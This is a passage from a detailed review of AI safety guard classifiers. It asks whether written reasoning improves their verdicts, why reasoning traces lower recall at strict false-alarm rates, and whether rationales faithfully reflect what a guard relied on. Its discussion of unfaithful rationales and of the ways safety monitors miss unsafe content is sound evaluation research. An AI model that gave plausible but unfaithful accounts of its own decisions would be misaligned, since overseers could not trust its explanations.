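Even a small gain may not come from the reasoning itself. The rationales contain GPT-4o's knowledge about why a message is harmful, which the label-only models never received. Liu and colleagues didn't test GuardReasoner with its reasoning switched off in this comparison, so the scores don't show how much of any gain comes from training on rationales and how much from writing them.

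### Fewer examples and unfamiliar policies

An NVIDIA study, *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), does separate the two. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard's training data, either with labels alone or with reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces after receiving the correct labels, and the team filtered out traces that mentioned those labels or rambled. One version learned both modes from a training set in which half the examples had traces and half had only labels. A marker at the start of each input indicated which mode to use.

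The team tested the models on ordinary safety benchmarks and on two benchmarks with policies that the models had not encountered in training. The table gives F1 out of 100:

| Training | Written before the verdict | Safety benchmarks | New policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Nothing | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Full traces | Full trace | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| One-sentence traces | One sentence | 84.1 | 85.4 |
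| Both modes | Nothing | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Both modes | Full trace | 84.6 | 86.8 |

On the safety benchmarks, the model trained to answer both with and without a trace did equally well either way. It also beat the label-only model by 1.5 points, so the traces seem to have helped during training but not when the model gave its verdicts. The differences are small, though, and the reported standard deviations, usually below half a point, come from running the same trained model several times, so they don't include variation between training runs.

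Writing a rationale did help with new policies. For the model with both modes, a trace added 1.3 points. The model trained on full traces beat the label-only model by 3.3 points, and nearly all of that difference comes from CoSA, a benchmark whose policies can contradict ordinary safety rules, for example by allowing slurs in a game. F1 rose from 81.8 to 88.2 on CoSA and from 87.1 to 87.6 on the other benchmark. A trace may lead the model to check the policy it has been given instead of applying the one it learned, which would explain the larger gain on CoSA. A one-sentence rationale didn't give the full benefit.

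Sreedhar and colleagues also conclude that guards trained on traces need much less data than label-only guards. With 5,000 random examples, their model reached 84.2, the same as with the full dataset. With 500, the average over four random samples was 74.6, but a model trained for 50 passes instead of five reached 82.8. A few thousand examples with traces are therefore enough, but the traces may not be the reason, because the main comparison has no label-only model trained on the same 5,000 examples. Such a model might also gain little from more data.

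#### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models reason about the developer's policy before they label content. According to the *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), developers can read the full reasoning trace and choose low, medium or high effort.

Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model got 46.3% right on OpenAI's internal test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. TechInformed identifies the comparison model as gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering. If so, both models wrote traces, and the three-point difference shows the value of training for this task rather than reasoning. The low percentages aren't comparable with accuracy on an ordinary safe-or-unsafe test, since this one involves several policies.

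OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of examples can beat these models, which is consistent with the NVIDIA results. Reasoning is most useful when the policy is new and there are few labels for it. It also takes a lot of compute. Maginative reports that OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total compute to safety reasoning in some recent launches.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

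The studies above mostly report F1 or accuracy at the model's default threshold. An operator who screens millions of harmless messages needs a much stricter one. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, measured recall when a guard may flag at most 1% of safe messages.

They compared nine models with and without a written trace. Five were general-purpose language models, three were reasoning models, and one was a Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's training data. They switched off a reasoning model's trace by inserting an empty one. The tests came from the same collection Liu and colleagues used: four sets of user prompts (ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, Aegis and WildGuard) and five sets of responses (HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuard).

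Each message needed a score, which the researchers calculated much as Shieldstral does, from the model's probabilities for "Unsafe" and "Safe" as the next word:

*s* = *p*("Unsafe") / (*p*("Unsafe") + *p*("Safe"))

In the reasoning condition, they did this after the model had finished its trace. Accuracy uses a threshold of 0.5, while recall at a 1% false positive rate uses a separate threshold for each test set. The table gives weighted averages over the nine sets:

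| Model | Accuracy with trace | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% with trace | Recall at 1% without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ 32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
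| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |

Writing a trace raised accuracy for seven of the nine models but lowered recall at the strict threshold for all of them. The fine-tuned guard's recall fell the most, from 40.0% to 13.8%, even though its accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Its recall fell on all nine test sets.

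Suppose this guard screens 100 unsafe and 10,000 safe messages. The operator picks a threshold according to how many false alarms the reviewers can handle:

| False alarms among 10,000 safe messages | Unsafe messages caught with trace | Unsafe messages caught without |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| 100 | 14 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| 300 | 32 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| 500 | 46 of 100 | 63 of 100 |

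When the guard raises 100 false alarms, about one in eight of its flags is correct with a trace, compared with about two in seven without one. At the default threshold, the guard with a trace would catch 77 of the 100 unsafe messages but also flag about 1,530 safe ones.

#### Was the accuracy gain real?

Chegini and colleagues describe a trade-off in which reasoning makes a guard more accurate overall but worse at strict thresholds. Their safety results suggest that even the overall gain is doubtful. AUROC, which covers all thresholds, was higher without reasoning for seven of the nine models and almost the same for the other two. The clearest case is the smallest Llama, which was 11 points less accurate without reasoning but had a higher AUROC (0.80 compared with 0.73). It ranked messages better, but 0.5 was evidently a poor threshold. An operator with some labelled examples might recover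 much of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold.

The fine-tuned guard was also at an unusual disadvantage without a trace, because all its training examples included one. Its accuracy without a trace fell from 80.0% before fine-tuning to 76.9% after. With a trace, it was only slightly more accurate than the original Llama without one.

Yet fine-tuning on these examples raised the recall of direct verdicts at a 1% false positive rate from 31.8% to 40.0%. The rationales may have helped during training here too, but no model was fine-tuned on the same labels without rationales, so training on the labels alone could also explain the gain.

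#### Why a trace pushes scores to the extremes

With a trace, most of the fine-tuned guard's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for messages it got wrong. Without one, many were between 0.3 and 0.7, and its errors tended to have more moderate scores. To see how the scores changed during reasoning, the researchers cut traces off after each token and calculated the score at that point. In one example from ToxicChat, the score of a harmless message rose from 0.09 to 0.99. The average score across many false alarms also rose steadily towards 1.

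The formula at the start of this section suggests why. The probability that a message is unsafe, over all the traces a model might write, is

*p*(unsafe | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) × *p*(unsafe | *x*, *r*)

where the sum runs over the possible traces. Suppose that 70% of a model's traces for a borderline message conclude that it is unsafe and 30% conclude that it is safe. After a trace that ends in "unsafe", the model gives that label a probability of 0.99, and after the opposite conclusion it gives it 0.01. The full sum is 0.70, which reflects the model's doubt. But the guard writes only one trace, so its score is either 0.99 or 0.01. The doubt is in the choice of trace, and the score no longer contains it.

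This does little harm at a threshold of 0.5, where 0.70 and 0.99 both mean "unsafe". A stricter threshold depends on how the guard ranks the messages it labels unsafe, and a safe message wrongly scored 0.99 can't be distinguished from an unsafe one with the same score. If more than 1% of safe messages get the highest scores, keeping false positives to 1% requires a threshold above those scores, which also misses many unsafe messages. On HarmBench and XSTest, the fine-tuned guard with a trace caught no unsafe messages at a 1% false positive rate.

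#### Combining both modes

Chegini and colleagues propose running the model with and without a reasoning trace and averaging the two scores. If two messages both score 0.99 after a trace but 0.8 and 0.3 without one, their averages are 0.90 and 0.65, so they are no longer tied.

The paper demonstrates this fix mainly on hallucination detection, where the model checks whether a given text supports an answer. On one set of questions about Covid, QwQ's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without a reasoning trace, 70.6% with one and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning therefore doesn't always lower recall. The trace helped here because it produced few confident false alarms.

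The safety results cover the five general-purpose models. On average, the combination had 77.9% accuracy and 30.6% recall, compared with 77.2% and 21.8% for reasoning alone and 74.6% and 31.1% for direct verdicts. The combination therefore kept the accuracy of reasoning and almost all the recall of direct verdicts, though for the largest Qwen model it lost three points of recall. The published results don't include the combination for the fine-tuned guard, where the problem was worst.

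Two changes to the prompt helped less. Telling QwQ to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat with a trace from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct verdicts remained better overall. Asking QwQ to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 gave an average recall of 15.5% with a trace and 10.0% without. With the same prompt, scores from the word probabilities gave 16.8% with a trace and 30.6% without. Models apparently state only a few numbers, so many messages share a score and the operator can't set the threshold finely enough.

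An operator could also reserve written reasoning for difficult messages. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a fast mode, a slow mode that reasons first, and a mixed mode that starts fast and escalates to reasoning when necessary. The mixed mode uses less compute than reasoning about every message, but if an escalated message gets its final score after a single reasoning trace, that score could have the same problem.

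### Learning from rationales without writing them

Two guard models from 2026 learn from written rationales but give their verdicts without writing any. Both use latent reasoning instead, where the intermediate steps are lists of numbers inside the model rather than words.

#### CoLaGuard

Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained CoLaGuard on the same data as GuardReasoner, leaving out the refusal task. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to write its reasoning in full. They then replaced the first written step with a latent one and retrained the model, then replaced the first two, and so on up to six. A last round of training removed any remaining written reasoning.

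Normally, a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, uses it to choose a word, and takes that word as its next input. In a latent step, CoLaGuard skips the choice and builds the next input from

α**h** + (1 − α)**e**

where **h** is the hidden state and **e** is a weighted average of the vectors for the words that the model would most likely have written. A small additional network then adapts the result. With α = 1, the model would simply feed its hidden state back to itself. Language models aren't used to such input, so the team lowered α to 0.6 during training. A version that only fed back hidden states scored about two points lower.

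The researchers also cut off the latent steps of the finished model to measure their effect. F1 is the average for prompts and responses:

| Model | Steps before the verdict | F1 | Time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLaGuard | None | 80.9 | 236 ms |
| CoLaGuard | 2 latent | 82.3 | 256 ms |
| CoLaGuard | 4 latent | 82.4 | 294 ms |
| CoLaGuard | 6 latent | 83.8 | 342 ms |
| GuardReasoner | Written reasoning | 83.8 | 4,408 ms |

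CoLaGuard matched GuardReasoner while running 12.9 times as fast. Sai and colleagues say they compared it with GuardReasoner without preference training, but the benchmark scores they list are from the finished model, which includes that training, so the match is slightly more impressive than they suggest.

CoLaGuard lost only 2.9 points when run without any latent steps. That drop may overstate the value of the steps, because the model was trained with six of them and one trained without any might have lost less.

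The remaining F1 of 80.9 doesn't prove that rationales help in training, because the paper compares it with the 75.6 of Llama Guard 3, which was trained on different data. (The true gap is probably larger, since two of Llama Guard 3's scores appear in the wrong columns. With the scores that Liu and colleagues report, its average is about 73.5.) The paper doesn't include a Llama trained on the same examples with labels alone, which would show how much the rationales contributed.

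#### LR-Guard

LR-Guard's teacher, a guard called ARBITER, writes the best case that a prompt is safe, the best case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. LR-Guard replaces these texts with 32 learned slots after the prompt: eight for the safe case, eight for the unsafe case and 16 for the comparison. It processes all the slots in a single pass instead of taking latent steps one after another.

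The slots were trained to produce representations similar to the teacher's for each of the three texts, to lead to the right label, and to contain enough information for a second component to reconstruct the teacher's reasoning. When the teacher's label was wrong, LR-Guard learned less from the teacher's cases for each side and nothing from the teacher's conclusion.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* compares the student, LR-Guard, with its teacher on three collections of prompts, with a separate model trained on each. LR-Guard had the higher F1 in six of the nine combinations of training and test data. The two were about equally accurate overall, with an average F1 of 79.8 for LR-Guard and 79.6 for the teacher.

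LR-Guard was 19.4 times as fast when it processed one prompt at a time, taking 0.5 seconds instead of 9.8, but 10.9 times as fast with 50 prompts at once. Liu and colleagues measured a smaller gap using software that accelerates text generation. GuardReasoner took 36 milliseconds per message and a label-only model took 14, a ratio of 2.6. The speedup may therefore be smaller on a busy, well-optimised server than for one message at a time.

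LR-Guard can also produce a readable trace explaining its verdict on request. It reconstructs this trace after the verdict and never feeds it back, so the trace can't improve the verdict.

#### Where the benefit lies

CoLaGuard and LR-Guard show that a guard can be just as accurate without writing out its reasoning, at least on familiar kinds of prompts. The NVIDIA model with two modes shows the same thing without using latent steps. Training can therefore provide most of any benefit that rationales bring on such prompts, though latent computation may add a little.

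The benefit may also be small. On WildGuard's test prompts, the label-only WildGuard model had an F1 of 88.9, the same as LR-Guard trained on the same collection, while ARBITER had 89.1. On Aegis 2.0, which none of the three had trained on, WildGuard scored 81.9, LR-Guard 82.3 and ARBITER 81.9. WildGuard uses a different language model, so it isn't a perfect control, but a large benefit from rationales should still appear in these scores.

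The main exception is new policies, where writing out a trace improved the NVIDIA model's verdicts beyond the gain from training on traces. The published tests of CoLaGuard and LR-Guard don't cover policies supplied at the time of use, so it is unclear whether latent steps would work as well as written traces for such policies.

### From single messages to conversations

The five studies with detailed results included almost no tests that depend on a long context. GuardReasoner, CoLaGuard and the guards in *Reasoning's Razor* judged single prompts or single exchanges, and LR-Guard judged only prompts. Sreedhar and colleagues used multi-turn dialogues for training, in which a model has to decide whether a turn stays on the topics the operator allows. Adding these dialogues to the safety data, with traces, raised F1 on new policies from 87.1 to 89.3. This shows that dialogue data can help a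 guard follow unfamiliar rules, but not that reasoning helps it follow a conversation.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models can classify both single messages and whole chats, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. Their score of 46.3% on the internal test doesn't show how well they classify whole chats in particular.

A trace may help more in a conversation than on a single message. The right verdict on "Yes, you should definitely do it!" depends on what "it" refers to. If the guard writes a trace first, the trace can include the fact that the other person asked about hurting themselves, right before the verdict. A guard that answers directly has to make that connection internally, in one pass.

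But the drawbacks may grow as well. Long dialogues can require a very low false positive rate per turn, about 0.05% in the earlier 20-turn example. At 0.1%, the strictest rate *Reasoning's Razor* reports, the fine-tuned guard caught 3.7% of unsafe messages with a trace and 19.8% without one. When writing a trace, a guard could also reason from a worrying early remark to a confident false alarm about a harmless request. And a guard that writes 260 tokens per check, as GuardReasoner does, would write 5,200 over 20 turns.

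Researchers could test whether writing a rationale helps a guard use the conversation with a dataset such as DiaSafety, where the reply looks harmless without its context. They could train one guard on the dataset's labels and another on the same labels with rationales, then run the second guard with and without having it write a rationale. They would need to compare recall at the same low false positive rate, then repeat the comparison with the context removed. If writing a rationale helps the guard use the conversation, its advantage should be smaller in the second comparison.

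## Does the rationale show why the classifier decided?

Rationales may not show what a classifier's verdicts depend on, even if they make it more accurate. Researchers have mostly tested words or turns that a model marks as evidence, and removing these changes many verdicts. Free-form rationales are harder to test, and some contradict the verdict or misdescribe the content.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between plausible rationales, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which identify what the model relied on. Suppose a guard flags the conversation about the fake note to a grandmother and explains, "The user plans to trick an elderly woman into sending money." This rationale is plausible because it is true. But the guard may have reacted only to the phrase "send money today", in which case it would also flag a student who asks their parents to "send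 money today" for the rent. The rationale would be the same either way, so reading it can't show whether it is faithful.

Reasoning traces have the same weakness. The usual reference is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) summarises it as showing that a model's written reasoning can look plausible without reflecting the actual basis of its decision. This can happen even when the verdict depends on the trace. For example, the phrase "send money today" could lead the guard to write a trace about fraud, which then leads to the verdict "unsafe". Editing the trace would change the verdict, but nothing in the trace would show that one phrase had triggered it.

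### Two deletion tests

DeYoung and colleagues proposed testing evidence by changing the input. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability of "unsafe" that a guard gives for a conversation *x*, and let *R* be the words or turns that its rationale cites. The two tests are

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

Comprehensiveness is high if removing the cited evidence greatly lowers the classifier's confidence. Sufficiency is low, which is better, if the cited evidence alone produces almost the same score as the full input.

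Suppose a guard reads only the user's four messages in the grandmother example. The last two are the request for a line begging for money and secrecy, and the remark that she is 84 and will think the note is real. The guard's score for all four messages is 0.95. The table gives invented scores for three possible rationales:

| Messages cited | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
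|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for money and secrecy | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Remark that she will believe it | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The two tests give different answers about which single message is the better explanation. The remark about the grandmother does better on comprehensiveness, because without it the note could be for a short story. But the remark by itself could be about a surprise party, so the request for money does better on sufficiency. A rationale that cites both messages does well on both tests, as it should when a conversation is unsafe because of how its turns combine.

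Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. Their example is US consumer credit, where a lender that refuses a loan must state principal reasons that reflect the actual basis of its decision. For a guard, comprehensiveness seems more useful to a user who wants to know which message caused a block, while sufficiency seems more useful to someone who will read only the cited turns.

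Both tests delete words, which can leave garbled text and change the classifier's score for that reason alone, so a fair test also measures the change from deleting the same number of random words. Comprehensiveness can also be misleadingly low when evidence is redundant. If a user makes the same threat twice and the rationale cites only one instance, the other can keep the score high after the cited one is deleted. A chatbot's replies add to this redundancy, because a reply containing the begging line reveals what the user asked for even after the request is deleted.

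DeYoung and colleagues' early results show that the more plausible explanation can be the less faithful one. They compared two ways of finding the words that mattered to a classifier. One used attention, the weights with which the model combines words. The other, LIME, alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. Attention matched the evidence people had marked better on five of seven datasets, but LIME's choices had higher comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, on all seven.

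DeYoung and colleagues also describe a design in which one model selects part of the text and another classifies only that part. The selected text is faithful by construction, in the sense that the classifier saw nothing else, but it doesn't show why the first model selected it.

### Which turns led to the unsafe reply?

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, looked for evidence across whole conversations. Their dataset, MTAG-Bench, has 4,167 synthetic conversations between simulated users and chatbots. They labelled the evidence by replaying conversations:

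1. A judge model finds the chatbot's first unsafe reply.
2. Software replaces one of the user's messages with a neutral one, such as a request to summarise the discussion so far.
3. The same chatbot answers again, while the user's other messages stay the same.
4. If the judge's unsafe score, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by at least 0.4, the replaced message counts as strong evidence. A fall of 0.25 to 0.4 counts as weak evidence.

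Replacing a message leaves a more natural conversation than deleting words does. But the labels show what led the chatbot to misbehave, which may not be what leads a guard to flag the conversation. A guard might flag a conversation because of a suspicious word that had no effect on the chatbot.

Only 824 of the conversations have turns labelled as evidence. Subramanian and colleagues used 582 of these to train MTAG-Probe, a hierarchical encoder of the kind described earlier, and kept the rest to choose the best version and test it. The model has separate outputs for whether the conversation is unsafe, which user turns are evidence and which words in them matter.

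The evaluation compares MTAG-Probe with two language models that were asked to name the evidence, the chatbot that had given the unsafe reply and the judge. It uses 250 conversations, 100 of which have labelled evidence. False attribution is the share of the other 150 in which a model named at least one turn as evidence.

| Source of the evidence | Turn F1 | Top-ranked turn is correct | False attribution |
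|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 63.6 | 85% | 28.7% |
| The chatbot that replied | 35.6 | 59% | 99.3% |
| The safety judge | 39.5 | 83% | 94.7% |

The judge was almost as good as MTAG-Probe at picking the most important turn, but it scored much lower overall because it nearly always flagged some turn as suspicious. Its choice of turns therefore gives little indication of whether its verdict is right.

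Some of these false attributions may have been reasonable. Of the 354 test conversations with usable turn labels, 237 had no labelled evidence. At least 55 of those 237 had the automatic label "unsafe", but no single replacement had lowered the score enough for a turn to be labelled as evidence. Naming a turn in one of these conversations isn't clearly wrong.

A separate set of 587 harmless conversations on sensitive subjects avoids this problem. The chatbot named evidence of harm in 93.9% of them, the judge in 81.6%, and MTAG-Probe, the trained model, in 42.2%. The chatbots and judges were small models from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how well current models would do.

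#### Does a guard's verdict depend on this evidence?

To test the evidence on other guards, Subramanian and colleagues used Geometry, a separate collection of multi-turn attacks. They deleted 15% of the user's words from conversations that a guard had flagged, then ran the guard again. The table shows how many verdicts changed to "safe":

| Guard | Conversations flagged | MTAG-Probe's evidence deleted | Random words deleted | Words from a risk list deleted |
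|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 926 | 50.6% | 17.7% | 7.2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 1,029 | 28.7% | 15.2% | 7.0% |

MTAG-Probe evidently found text that affected Llama Guard's verdicts, although it had no access to that model's internal workings. It was less successful with ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. An explanation can fit one guard better than another, so an operator who wants to explain verdicts should run the deletion test on the guard in use. The test also needs a control, because deleting random words changed about one in six of Llama Guard's verdicts.

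The test covers only a small part of the harmful material, because deleting evidence can explain why a guard flagged a conversation but not why it missed one. Of the 8,057 harmful conversations in Geometry, Llama Guard flagged 11.5% and ShieldGemma 12.8%.

Choosing the right turn seems to matter more than choosing the right words in it. In a similar test on MTAG-Probe's detector, deleting the detector's evidence changed 48.4% of unsafe verdicts, while deleting random stretches of text of the same length from the same turns changed 44.0%.

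Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the evidence and had the chatbot rewrite its later replies. The final reply went from unsafe to safe in 84.3% of 99 conversations, compared with 49.5% after random deletions. This confirms that the evidence influenced the chatbot, but much of the effect comes simply from disrupting the conversation.

The evidence was also plausible. Two people marked the essential turns in 117 conversations that they both considered unsafe. In 99.1% of these conversations, MTAG-Probe's selection included a turn that both people had marked, compared with 34.8% for random selections of the same number of turns.

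### Better detection without better evidence

A guard model can detect unsafe conversations accurately and still be poor at identifying the evidence behind its verdicts. Subramanian and colleagues trained several variants of MTAG-Probe, and three detected unsafe conversations slightly better than the full model but were worse at finding evidence whose deletion changed the verdict. In the table, average precision summarises detection across all thresholds, and the last column shows how many of a model's own unsafe verdicts changed when its top evidence was deleted.

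| Version | Detection (average precision) | Turn F1 | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 94.5 | 61.9 | 48.4% |
| No connections between turns | 97.5 | 50.6 | 17.0% |
| Original text encoder kept unchanged | 96.1 | 59.7 | 45.1% |
| All tasks trained from the start | 95.0 | 55.8 | 31.3% |

The version without connections between turns encodes each turn separately and combines them only for the final verdict. It still recognises most unsafe conversations in this dataset, perhaps by their topic or one revealing message. But it can't learn that the remark about the grandmother matters because of the earlier request for money.

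The 17.0% figure may also be low because the model relies on many weak clues spread over the whole conversation, in which case no 15% of the words would account for its verdict. The evidence would then be incomplete but not necessarily wrong. However, turn F1, which doesn't depend on the model's own verdict, also fell, from 61.9 to 50.6. Each version was trained only once, so the small differences in detection could be chance.

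A fifth version, trained only to detect unsafe conversations, had an average precision of 96.3 and a turn F1 of 6.8. This contrast is less meaningful than it looks because the version's evidence came from untrained outputs.

#### Limits of MTAG-Bench

The conversations are synthetic, and models from the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families wrote many of the user's messages in advance. Real users are often less clear about what they want. MTAG-Probe's choices also depend on wording. When Subramanian and colleagues paraphrased the user's messages, intending to keep the meaning the same, turn F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9.

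MTAG-Probe also selects evidence only from the user's turns. If a chatbot suggests the begging line unprompted and the user accepts it, the most important turn is the chatbot's, and MTAG-Probe can't select it. In *CompanionSafe*, by contrast, the cited replies all come from the chatbot.

Some of the automatic labels are unreliable. Both human annotators confirmed the "unsafe" label for 84.2% of conversations with strong replay evidence, but for 41.9% of those that only language models had confirmed. The annotators mostly agreed with each other (kappa = 0.78), so the problem is the labels. Label errors affect the detection scores more than the evidence scores, because 96 of the 117 unsafe test conversations with labelled turns come from the groups with replay evidence for specific phrases.

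### Correct verdicts with false reasons

A rationale can also misdescribe the content. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify memes (images combined with text) as harmful or harmless. They used four datasets of memes about Covid, US politics, women and the LGBTQ+ Pride movement.

They first split each rationale into simple factual claims about the image and had another model check them. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, the checker found no support for 19% to 27% of Qwen's claims, depending on the dataset. In one published example, a model mistook a scene with the film villain Thanos for a video game and wrongly said he was holding a gun.

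Wang and colleagues then took rationales without visual errors and checked whether they gave the right reason. The datasets include labels for whom a meme attacks, what kind of misogyny it contains or what stance it takes. The table covers memes that Qwen3-8B-VL correctly classified as harmful:

| Subject of the memes | What the rationale had to identify | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covid | Target | 14.3% |
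| US politics | Target | 27.1% |
| Misogyny | Type | 16.1% |
| LGBTQ+ Pride | Stance | 45.1% |

Accuracy figures count all these verdicts as successes. A more accurate method can also give worse reasons. Thyme, which lets a model crop and enlarge parts of an image, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the Pride memes from 60.2% to 74.6%, but the model's score for giving the right reason, averaged over three kinds of error, fell from 72.7 to 65.3.

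Some of the errors may come from the measurement, because a language model assigned each rationale to a category and a meme can attack more than one target. Visual errors, such as mistaking a bleach bottle for cough drops, also don't carry over directly to text. But a guard reading a dialogue could still name the wrong target or attribute the chatbot's words to the user.

Training can reduce the errors. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for claims that the image supported, and for using visual tools only when they improved its rationale. On the Pride memes, the share of supported claims rose from 75.7% to 95.8%. The training used the same kind of automatic check that produced these scores, so the model may partly have learned to pass that check.

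#### False reasons can be faithful

These tests measure whether a rationale is true, not whether it is faithful. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for scientific models. A faithful explanation correctly reports what a model relies on, even if the model is wrong about the world.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a model mistook a bleach bottle for cough drops and therefore called a meme about drinking bleach harmless. Its rationale was false but may have been faithful, and it would help a developer find the mistake. The rationale about tricking the grandmother is true, but it would be unfaithful if the guard had reacted only to "send money today". Checking a rationale against the conversation can reveal that it is false, but not that it is unfaithful.

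### Evidence phrases and written arguments

Before its verdict, ARBITER, Islam and colleagues' guard model and the teacher of LR-Guard, generates arguments for both sides and compares them. After its verdict, it lists the exact words that make the prompt unsafe. It gives no such evidence for prompts it labels safe, so its output can't explain why it missed something harmful.

Islam and colleagues tested the listed words by deleting them from unsafe prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged, using three versions of the model and three test sets. The average probability of "unsafe" was 0.99 before the deletions, and removing all the listed words lowered it by between 0.44 and 0.81. The smallest drop left it at 0.56, so the model probably still classified many prompts in that test as unsafe.

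The drops are large, but the test didn't compare them with the effect of random deletions. Removing the main verb and object from a short request may leave almost nothing to judge, whether or not the model relied on those words. The test also measured only comprehensiveness, so it doesn't show whether the listed words were enough for the verdict. It covered only single prompts and left out false alarms, where a user who appeals would most need to know what went wrong.

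The written comparison is less closely tied to the verdict. Two people read the reasoning for 200 prompts and found that the comparison agreed with the final label about 85% of the time. In the other cases, it favoured the other side or may have favoured neither, since ARBITER can use only 40 tokens for it.

ARBITER's training may have caused some of this disagreement. The base model wrote the training arguments without knowing the correct label, so it could not just defend a given answer. But the training data followed every argument with the correct verdict. When the base model had argued for the wrong side, ARBITER was trained to write that argument and then contradict it. Islam and colleagues added a training term that pulls the comparison towards the correct side, which should reduce the problem.

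#### Matching the verdict isn't enough

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, studied such contradictions in other guards. The guards sometimes answered "safe" when their rationale identified a harmful request, or "unsafe" when it described a harmless one. To find these cases, the team scored whether the rationale applies the policy correctly and, separately, whether the verdict follows from the rationale.

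A contradiction between the rationale and the verdict is good evidence that the rationale didn't determine the verdict. Agreement is much weaker evidence that it did, because a guard could produce a verdict first and then write a rationale to fit it. ConsisGuard's training might encourage this. The model that wrote its training rationales received the correct labels before writing, and the team kept only rationales that fitted them. This teaches a guard to write rationales that match its verdicts, whether or not the verdicts depend on them.

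The team therefore also trained the internal components involved in reasoning and in the verdict to keep the relationship they had in the most consistent examples. This raised average F1 from 81.1 to 81.6 on prompts and from 80.8 to 81.7 on responses, but better scores don't prove that the verdict depends on the reasoning. A more direct test would be to replace a guard's rationale with one for the opposite verdict and check whether the guard's answer changes.

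### Rationales written after the verdict

A rationale written after the verdict can't have caused it, but it could still describe the cause accurately. The deletion tests apply in the same way, because they depend only on which evidence the rationale cites. Without such a test, readers have little reason to trust the description. For example, LR-Guard's reconstructed traces come from a component trained to reproduce ARBITER's reasoning, so they can resemble that reasoning without accurately describing how LR-Guard reached its own verdicts.

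Another approach is to derive the decision from the stated reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Its logic solver derives the decision and records each step. It also lists the assumptions behind the decision and the conditions that would reverse it, so a person can correct an assumption and run the system again.

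A guard built this way might record that the user asked for a message begging for money, that the story in it was invented and that the recipient would believe it. The guard would then apply a rule against fraud and return "unsafe". The record would faithfully show how those facts led to the verdict, but a language model would probably still have to extract the facts from the conversation, and it could make mistakes for reasons the record doesn't show. Many safety policies also depend on judgements that are hard to write as logical rules, such as whether a joke is cruel.

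### Is a correct reason enough?

One could object that faithfulness matters less than whether the stated reason is correct. An operator has to decide whether a message breaks the rules. If the user is planning a scam and the policy forbids helping with scams, the block is justified even if the guard reacted to an irrelevant phrase. People can check such a reason against the conversation and the policy without knowing how the guard works. The two scores used for ConsisGuard reflect this difference, since a rationale can apply the policy correctly even if the verdict doesn't follow from it.

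This is a good argument for judging a single case, provided that someone checks the reason. It is much weaker when people use the rationale to predict what the guard will do next. If the guard reacts to the phrase "send money today", readers can't tell from a correct explanation about fraud that it will also flag a student who needs rent money. They may also believe a scammer's next message is safe when the guard passes it only because the phrase is missing.

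Similarly, if rationales consistently mention fraud, a developer may collect more examples of fraud when the guard needs harmless examples with the same phrase. Shanklin and colleagues make the general point that an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error and misdirect the attempt to fix it.

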